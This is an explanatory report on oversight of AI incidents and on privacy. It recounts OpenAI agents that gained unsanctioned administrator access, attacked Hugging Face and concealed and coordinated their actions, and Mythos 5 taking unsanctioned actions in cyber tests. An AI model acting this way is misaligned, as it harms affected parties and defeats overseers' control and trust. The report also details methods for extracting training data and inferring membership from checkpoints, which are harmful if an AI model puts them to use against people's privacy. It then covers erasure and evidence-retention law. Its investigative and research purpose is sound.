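METR had published proposals for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Under its proposals, investigators would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the company's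 planned remedies would address the cause.

| Access that METR proposes | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which they used for analysis |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly all the relevant transcripts for one week, most with small gaps |
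| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI classifiers run over the training data, to count similar incidents | None |
| Removal of parts of the training data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was narrower. Its agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things.

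### The dispute over independence

OpenAI gave practical reasons for most of the limits. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the board that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. After their first visit, the researchers asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying a complete set would take substantially longer to assemble. It also removed some figures and technical details to protect its intellectual property, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

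In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) accept that there could be legitimate reasons for such limits, but object that OpenAI set them. The company had strong incentives of its own, yet it chose the investigators, decided what they saw and will decide what to do about the findings. The period it chose left out late May, when one of its teams had already noticed an agent using a message board. Jackson and Ford also report Greenblatt's comment that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, and Cotra's view that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer access.

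The researchers praised OpenAI for answering their questions and supplying more data than it had first planned. They also disclosed their worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this worry had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

The history of the dataset supports both sides. Outsiders found a serious gap in the data, and OpenAI confirmed it and then filled most of it, which a company trying to hide the facts would probably not have done. But if OpenAI had declined to arrange the third visit, the published account would have rested on about 30% of the relevant activity, and nobody could have forced OpenAI to provide the rest.

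Later work at Anthropic has had similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It removed nothing, but the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

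An outside body is in a stronger position when it runs the test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute observed the behaviour directly and published its own report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

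METR's inquiry into Anthropic's other four incidents has wider terms than the one at OpenAI. It was to run for an initial eight weeks, which could be extended, and it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Staff may share confidential information with the investigators. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, but METR had published no findings by early December 2026.

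## Personal data that can be recovered from models and checkpoints

The transcripts and checkpoints these inquiries depend on also hold information about people. A text search will find the names in a transcript. It is much harder to tell what someone could recover from a checkpoint, which is only a file of numbers, and having hundreds of checkpoints to compare changes what they could recover.

### Four kinds of disclosure

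Suppose the developer of the property firm's agent trained it on a tenant's complaint that described the mould in her flat and gave her phone number. People often confuse four terms that would mean different things for her.

| Term | What it would mean for the tenant | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The weights retain details of this complaint, beyond what the model learned about complaints in general | That anyone can get the details out |
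| Extraction | The model writes out the complaint or the phone number when someone prompts it | That this file was the source. The text may have had other copies, or been easy to guess |
| Model inversion | Someone uses the model's predictions about her to work out that she has asthma | That her record was in the training data |
| Membership inference | Someone who already has the complaint judges that it was in the training data | That the model could reproduce it. The judgement may also be wrong |

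*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) treats the extraction of a long, distinctive passage as evidence that the weights contain it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, because a model can also work out a text it has not memorised. For example, a model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ might calculate all 31 digits. To distinguish memorisation from working out, researchers can test how often a model produces comparable text that it never saw in training.

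Fredrikson and colleagues developed model inversion in 2014, using a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They inferred patients' genetic markers from their doses and basic details such as age. A year later they used the confidence scores of a face-recognition system to reconstruct recognisable images of people from their names. The warfarin model had learned a relationship between genes and doses that also holds for patients outside its training data. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, therefore describe the results of inversion as aggregate statistics, not information about specific training records. The face-recognition attack came closer to recovering training data, because the system had learned each name from that person's photographs.

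Language models don't normally have a separate output for each person, so the face reconstructions have no direct equivalent, but these models can still be used to infer hidden attributes. For example, a model that has learned how a company forms its email addresses can guess an employee's address from her name, even if that address was never in its training data. A correct guess may still harm her, but deleting her records wouldn't prevent the model from making it.

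### How many attempts extraction takes

Because sampling is random, a passage that doesn't appear on one attempt may appear on another. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore describes extraction by the number of attempts and the chance of success. If one attempt yields a passage with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent attempts yield it at least once is

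1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 63%. A test with a single attempt would nearly always miss the passage.

The value of *q* is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, *q* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anyone with the weights can calculate it by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. This requires already having the passage, so it suits a developer checking for a known record. Someone without the passage has to sample outputs and may not recognise the correct one. If 1,000 attempts produce hundreds of different phone numbers, for example, they have no way to tell from the outputs alone which number is real.

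### Books in open and commercial models

Much of the best evidence on extraction comes from copyright disputes. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model the next 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with the following 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. As a control, they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Chance therefore can't explain the passages that passed the threshold.

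Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but some had memorised very large parts of some books. The table gives the share of each of two novels made up of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
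| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* when given only the first few words of the first chapter. Yet its extraction rate was only about 0.6% across random passages from the collection of almost 200,000 books that included *Harry Potter*. A low average rate is therefore weak evidence about how much of a particular book can be extracted, and would be equally weak evidence about a particular person's data.

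Commercial products add safeguards between the user and the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

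Tests on famous novels are a poor guide to whether a private record, such as a tenant's complaint, can be recovered from a model. Cooper and colleagues included popular books partly because they expected copies of the text elsewhere in the training data to increase memorisation, and most private records have no such copies.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained about them was memorisation. As they added data, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 TB, roughly 2,000 times as much. Because text compresses well, the model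 might hold somewhat more than a two-thousandth of its training text, but far from all of it.

Estimates of how much a model can memorize depend on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 for another family of small models. For the small set of weights that LoRA adds in fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and treats its estimates as lower bounds.

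A model's limited capacity protects the average record much better than any particular one. A ten-digit phone number contains at most about 33 bits (log₂ 10¹⁰), so ten of a model's several billion parameters would be enough to store it at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen. The completions that still succeeded came from generalisation. These findings are consistent with the results for *Harry Potter*, which probably had many copies in the training data.

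### Email addresses and phone numbers

Evidence about personal details themselves is scarcer and more disputed. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the public training data of the Pythia models, checked the results by hand, and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and checked whether the model's most probable continuation contained the whole item.

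| Model | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2.34% | 4.72% | 1.64% | 1.23% |
| 1 billion | 12.62% | 7.87% | 3.28% | 1.23% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.63% | 14.17% | 3.28% | 4.94% |

The largest model completed 13.6% of all the items and the smallest 2.7%. The largest model's answers were about as similar to the real items halfway through training as at the end, so an early checkpoint isn't necessarily safer.

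*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) argues that such tests overstate memorisation because the prompt often reveals the answer. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In nearly all the successes, the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the name used to form an email address. In many of the successful phone number completions, the prompt contained a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts that overlapped little with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

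Some of the 13.6% may therefore be good guesses, since Subramani and colleagues did not separate items by overlap. But the two groups also used different models and training data, and when an address resembles its owner's name, the overlap test can't show whether the model memorised it, guessed it or both. The stronger evidence for Luo and colleagues is that their models almost never produced the addresses that were hard to guess, which they should also have produced if memorisation were widespread.

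Fine-tuning on a small private dataset may be riskier than pretraining on the web. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to leak their fine-tuning data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the data was a poor predictor of whether the model memorised it, so a developer can't assume that a rare detail is safe.

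### Judging whether a record was in the training data

A tenant may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her complaint. Membership inference tries to answer this by checking whether the model assigns the complaint a higher probability than it would have without training on it. Researchers often score a method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

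*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known membership inference attacks by training more than 4,000 models. It compared each tested model with 128 others trained on random halves of the same pool of data. Under typical training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion parameters. More passes through the data raised the AUC, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

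Correctly identifying a record as training data did not mean that its text could be recovered. Of the 1,000 records that the method most confidently assigned to one model's training data, 713 were in it. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually clean test on the open model OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training in the original order, but replaced some of the text with 7,814 other documents. Each of these was chosen at random from a pair of similar documents, and the other was left out. For comparison, they used the officially released model, which was trained on the same data without the substitutions.

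For new documents used once in training, comparison with the twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out of training, the test identified only 3.8% of those used. At those rates, if a developer had trained on the records of 200 out of 100,000 tenants, the test would correctly flag about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the others. Without the twin or another reference model, the methods did little better than guessing.

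Three other results are less reassuring. The test caught 6% of research papers that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although these figures rest on only about 100 pairs at each level. With a separate threshold for each type of text, it caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Short, formulaic records such as repair requests might be similarly easy to detect. Groups of documents were easier still, since 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the collection. A regulator could therefore learn more easily whether a developer had used a firm's whole archive than a single complaint.

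The test also requires comparison with unused documents of the same kind. The model assigned higher probability even to research papers that were not in its training data, because it had trained on similar ones. This increase was larger than the extra effect of including a particular paper, so a careless comparison could wrongly suggest that a developer had used a document.

### What two checkpoints reveal together

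A continually updated model leaves a series of checkpoints, each of which differs from the previous one only because of the training between them. If a sentence becomes much more probable from one checkpoint to the next, the update probably contained that sentence or something like it.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 extra tokens from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. They compared the two models to find which phrases starting with "Turkey" had become more likely. "Turkey searched an American plane", which appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the comments, ranked second. When they searched the updated model alone, the phrase was not in the top 10,000. In another test, the phrases whose likelihood had risen most were enough for someone with no prior knowledge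 of the added messages to tell that they were about ice hockey.

Outsiders may not need the weights to recover personal data. *Updates-Leak* (2019) describes attacks that use only the changes in a model's outputs to reconstruct data used in an update. For fine-tuned language models, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that comparing a model's token probabilities with those of its base model is a strong test of whether a text was in the fine-tuning data.

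Later training tends to weaken these traces. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted an invented sentence and measured how much an update raised the probabilities of its five words, on a scale with a maximum of 5. The score was 3.27 just after the update but 0.26 after further training on public text. Banaei and colleagues tracked their documents through a series of checkpoints and found that the effect of each one jumped and then faded. About 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further training steps, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, researchers could retrieve 54.9% of a set of extractable pretraining samples from one model before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterward. A developer that keeps only its latest model therefore keeps weaker traces of old data than one that archives every checkpoint.

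Comparing checkpoints reveals less when more training separates them. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the twin with the checkpoint from before the whole 50-billion-token stage, the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.603. Checkpoints five hours apart, like Composer's, should allow much closer comparisons, and each update would draw only on users whose interactions went into that cycle. But Composer learns from rewards, while these experiments trained models to predict the added text, so the results don't show how much of its users' wording Composer's updates retain.

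Investigators make the same comparisons between checkpoints to learn what an update taught a model, so an archive kept for them can also help someone else look for personal data used in the update. Goodfire's method for exposing rare behaviours exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints, and *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks the tokens whose scores changed most to work out what fine-tuning taught a model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) detects from the weight changes alone that a model was trained to comply with harmful requests. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the weights before and after fine-tuning to search for data that would have trained the model equally well, though such data need not include any of the original records.

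### When a deletion exposes the deleted record

Retraining a model after deleting a record creates another pair of models to compare. For example, the one-weight model from the discussion of influence functions was trained on 1, 2 and 9, and its weight was their mean, 4. If the developer deletes the 9 and retrains the model, the weight becomes 1.5. Anyone who knows both weights and the number of records can then calculate the deleted record as 3 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 9, which they couldn't do from either weight alone.

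Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, reconstructed a deleted record almost perfectly from linear regression models, which fit a weighted sum to the data. They extended the attack to other kinds of model trained on tables and images. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) had already found that access to the model from both before and after the deletion generally makes it easier to tell that a deleted record was once in the training data. In experiments with image classifiers, *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to both versions also revealed that records nobody had deleted were in the training data.

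Language models are too complex for such exact subtraction, but Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a weaker version of the effect in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They fine-tuned a model on synthetic patient notes, then fine-tuned again from the starting weights without some of the notes. An attacker who knew a few details, such as a patient's name and date of birth, tried to recover the rest. The rate of exact matches was 0% with the new model alone, 14% with the old one alone, and 21% with both. Most of the danger therefore came from the old checkpoint.

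The comparison helped most when the old model had memorised the data only moderately. On a set of news articles, it raised the rate of exact recovery from 10.1% to 22.4% for the small model Phi-1.5, and from 38.4% to 43.8% for Llama 2 7B, from which more of the text could be recovered without it. These attacks started with half of each passage, so the rates don't measure how often someone with no information would succeed.

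Mixing other changes into the update offered little protection. When Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated data as they had removed, the success rate fell only slightly. Adding random noise to the training steps worked better, but only at levels that left the model barely more useful than before fine-tuning.

An attacker needs both versions of the model, or at least saved outputs from the old one. A developer can restrict access to its own checkpoints, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. For models that users can only query, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that returning only some of the model's predictions made the comparison less effective without making the model less useful.

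## Erasure rights and legal duties to keep evidence

Suppose the tenant who complained about the mould in her flat lives in the European Union and asks the agent's developer to erase everything it holds about her. Her complaint could be in the training data, the conversation logs, the archived checkpoints and the model now in service. The scope of her right to erasure depends on where the complaint is held, and other laws require companies to keep some of these records for investigators and courts.

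### What a request for erasure requires

The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The property firm is the controller of the repair records, and a developer that trains its own model on them would normally be a controller too.

Article 17 lists six grounds for erasure. The tenant can ask for erasure if, for example, the controller no longer needs her data for its original purpose, she withdraws the consent the controller relied on, or the controller used the data unlawfully. The controller must normally respond within a month, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*.

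The two exceptions that matter most after an incident let a controller keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The obligation must come from EU or member state law in the EU's text, and from domestic law in the UK's version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), so an American court order doesn't meet this exception by itself. The exception for legal claims has no such limit in its wording, so it may cover evidence for a foreign lawsuit, but only if keeping that evidence is necessary for the lawsuit.

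Even when nobody requests erasure, the storage limitation principle in Article 5 allows a controller to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. A developer that archives every conversation must be able to explain what the archive is for and why it needs the oldest entries.

Article 18 provides an alternative to erasure called restriction. As ISW Legal summarises it, the controller stores the data but doesn't otherwise use it. The tenant might prefer this if she wanted to sue over damp that had made her ill, because she could ask the firm to keep her complaint as evidence and stop using it for anything else. The firm could then use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. Article 18 gives this choice to the person, in defined situations, so a controller that has to erase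 incident records can't decide to restrict them instead.

### Training data and conversation logs

The right to erasure applies most clearly to training data, because a dataset contains the complaint as text. A developer that can find the complaint and has no ground for keeping it must delete it, along with copies in rollouts and preprocessed files. After that, the developer cannot exactly replay any update that used the complaint.

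Whether the developer has a ground for keeping it depends on the legal basis for using the complaint. Developers often rely on legitimate interests, which can justify using data without consent if the need for it outweighs the interests of the people concerned. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis when it refused an urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. The tenant's case would be stronger because she sent her complaint to a landlord and had no reason to expect an AI company to train on it. She could also object under Article 21, and the developer would then have to show compelling grounds for continuing.

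If the developer had no valid basis, the consequences could go beyond her record. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets out their powers in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An authority can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority can consider whether retraining would remedy the infringement.

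Conversation logs also hold readable text, but an incident changes the reasons for keeping them. Before 14 June, the developer might justify keeping them for a short period to fix faults and detect abuse. After the agent deleted the repair records, both the firm and the developer could expect a legal claim, so they could refuse to erase the log of that session. The exception for legal claims would not obviously cover other customers' conversations from the same day, although investigators might want them for comparison.

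### Whether weights contain personal data

European authorities have disagreed about whether checkpoints and the deployed model contain anything to erase. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the narrowest view in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The paper concludes that a language model stores no personal data, so people can demand the erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model.

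The paper's argument starts with how models represent text. The name "Mia Müller" is split into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. Training adjusts how strongly such fragments are associated with each other. The paper contrasts these fragments and associations with data that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses and exam answers, which link directly to a particular person.

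The paper accepts that attackers have extracted training data from some fine-tuned models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Hamburg argues that extraction takes expertise, time and usually access to the original training data to confirm the result, and that bypassing a model's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

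The EDPB rejected such a general answer five months later. In its view, a model built to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. Other models need individual assessment. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests for every person whose data trained it:

- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
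- The likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both tests cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, how the developer has released the model, and whether someone could get direct access to the weights.

The EDPB's approach fits the technical evidence better. It matters whether a name can be reconstructed, not whether it is stored in fragments, because an ordinary text file also stores a name as pieces that mean nothing individually. Most records in a large model probably can't be reconstructed, which supports Hamburg's description of the typical case. But researchers have recovered long passages with simple prompts, so extraction doesn't always require a sophisticated attack. Because the EDPB's test applies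 to each person, a low average extraction rate isn't enough to pass it.

Other authorities and lawyers have mostly moved towards case-by-case assessment. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that another German state authority accepted in October 2024 that numbers encoding data can identify a person. The Swiss law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether someone is identifiable depends on which prompts people are likely to use in a given application. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, took the EDPB's view as its starting point in its 2025 *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

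Court decisions since then have not settled the question. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. By that reasoning, a checkpoint could be personal data for the developer, which also has the training data, but not for an auditor who could not realistically identify anyone. In two copyright cases in November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that a model's weights store no training text.

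The EDPB's test could treat the deployed model and the archive differently. Users may be able to reach the deployed model only through a product with filters, which makes extraction less likely. The archive is closed to outsiders, but the test also covers the means available to the developer, who has the weights, the neighbouring checkpoints and perhaps the tenant's original complaint. If the tenant proved that the model could reproduce her phone number, removing it from the deployed model would leave it in every older checkpoint that had memorised it. The EDPB mentions unlearning as one possible safeguard, but doesn't explain how a developer should erase one person's data from an archive of checkpoints.

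### European duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act and its new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, favor keeping evidence. Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The property firm's file-tidying agent would probably not count as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028.

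| Rule | What it means for logs | What it means for training records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Nothing | Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of the training data, but not the data itself |
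| AI Act, Article 73 | No retention period | No retention period, but a limit on altering the system during an investigation |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | A court can order disclosure of relevant logs that the defendant has | The same applies to relevant training records |

A provider might meet the duty to keep logs under Article 12 without saving the full context that a rerun needs. The article requires a system to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain.

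The duty to keep logs also fits awkwardly with the right to erasure, because each law has an exception for the other. Article 19 sets a six-month minimum unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR lets a controller refuse erasure when the law obliges it to keep the data. The most natural reading is that a provider can refuse to erase a required log during the six months but needs a separate reason to keep it longer.

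Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation that describes where the training data came from, how they selected and labelled it, and what changes they made to the system over its lifetime. This could help investigators decide which update to examine. To replay that update, they would also need the datasets, rollouts, rewards and old checkpoints, which the Act doesn't require providers to keep.

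Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and the gravest disruptions. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

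The wording leaves a large gap for continually updated models, because it restricts only investigations that alter the system, and a scheduled update is not an investigation. A developer with a five-hour cycle like Composer's could replace the model dozens of times before the deadline. An authority might argue that the rule's purpose covers these updates too, but the text doesn't clearly say so. The text also doesn't require the developer to save the old checkpoint, and the developer can alter the system without the authorities' consent once it has informed them. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

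A separate duty, under Article 55, already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to track, document and report serious incidents. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that they did not roll back anything already in force. But Article 55 doesn't specify which checkpoints or training records a developer must keep either.

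The Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers an incentive to keep evidence. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. If an injured person shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

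The directive doesn't contain a general duty to preserve evidence, but a developer that tries to avoid disclosure by having no records would be taking a risk. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Without records, the developer would struggle to rebut the presumption.

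Continual updating could also extend the period of liability. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification, including one caused by the system's own continuous learning, can start a new period. The directive protects only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the property firm couldn't use it to claim for its lost repair records.

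### The order to keep ChatGPT's conversations

In a copyright case against OpenAI, users' deletions conflicted directly with a court's need for evidence. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. American law requires a company to stop routinely deleting relevant records once it faces a lawsuit, but OpenAI continued to delete some conversations, including ones users had asked it to remove.

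In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it had still not said whether it would preserve those conversations without an order, and the publishers had supplied figures suggesting there were a great many. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI from then on to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

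The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users and many companies that built products on OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). Deleted conversations covered by the order would normally have disappeared within 30 days. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, objected that the order broke the company's promises to users because of speculation that the publishers might find something useful. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

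OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users may delete conversations because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving conversations would understate the extent of infringement. The same bias could arise after an incident, since someone who had misused an agent would have a reason to delete the record.

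OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever the users were.

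The European exemption ended the legal problem but left unsettled whether keeping the data had been lawful under the GDPR. When users asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI replied that it had to follow the law but that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. In the months before the exemption, OpenAI kept conversations that Europeans had deleted because an American order required it to, and such an order is not a legal obligation under EU law. OpenAI could have relied on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, but it would have had to explain why defending a copyright case required so many people's conversations.

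The preserved logs were still hard to use. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then resisted handing over the full sample. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had taken additional steps to protect users by removing identifying information. When OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, it contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

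In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also say that deletions continued after the May 2025 order, so OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to accept as fact that the logs showed substantial copying.

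OpenAI disputes this account. According to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026), the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars supplying evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine in heavily contested cases.

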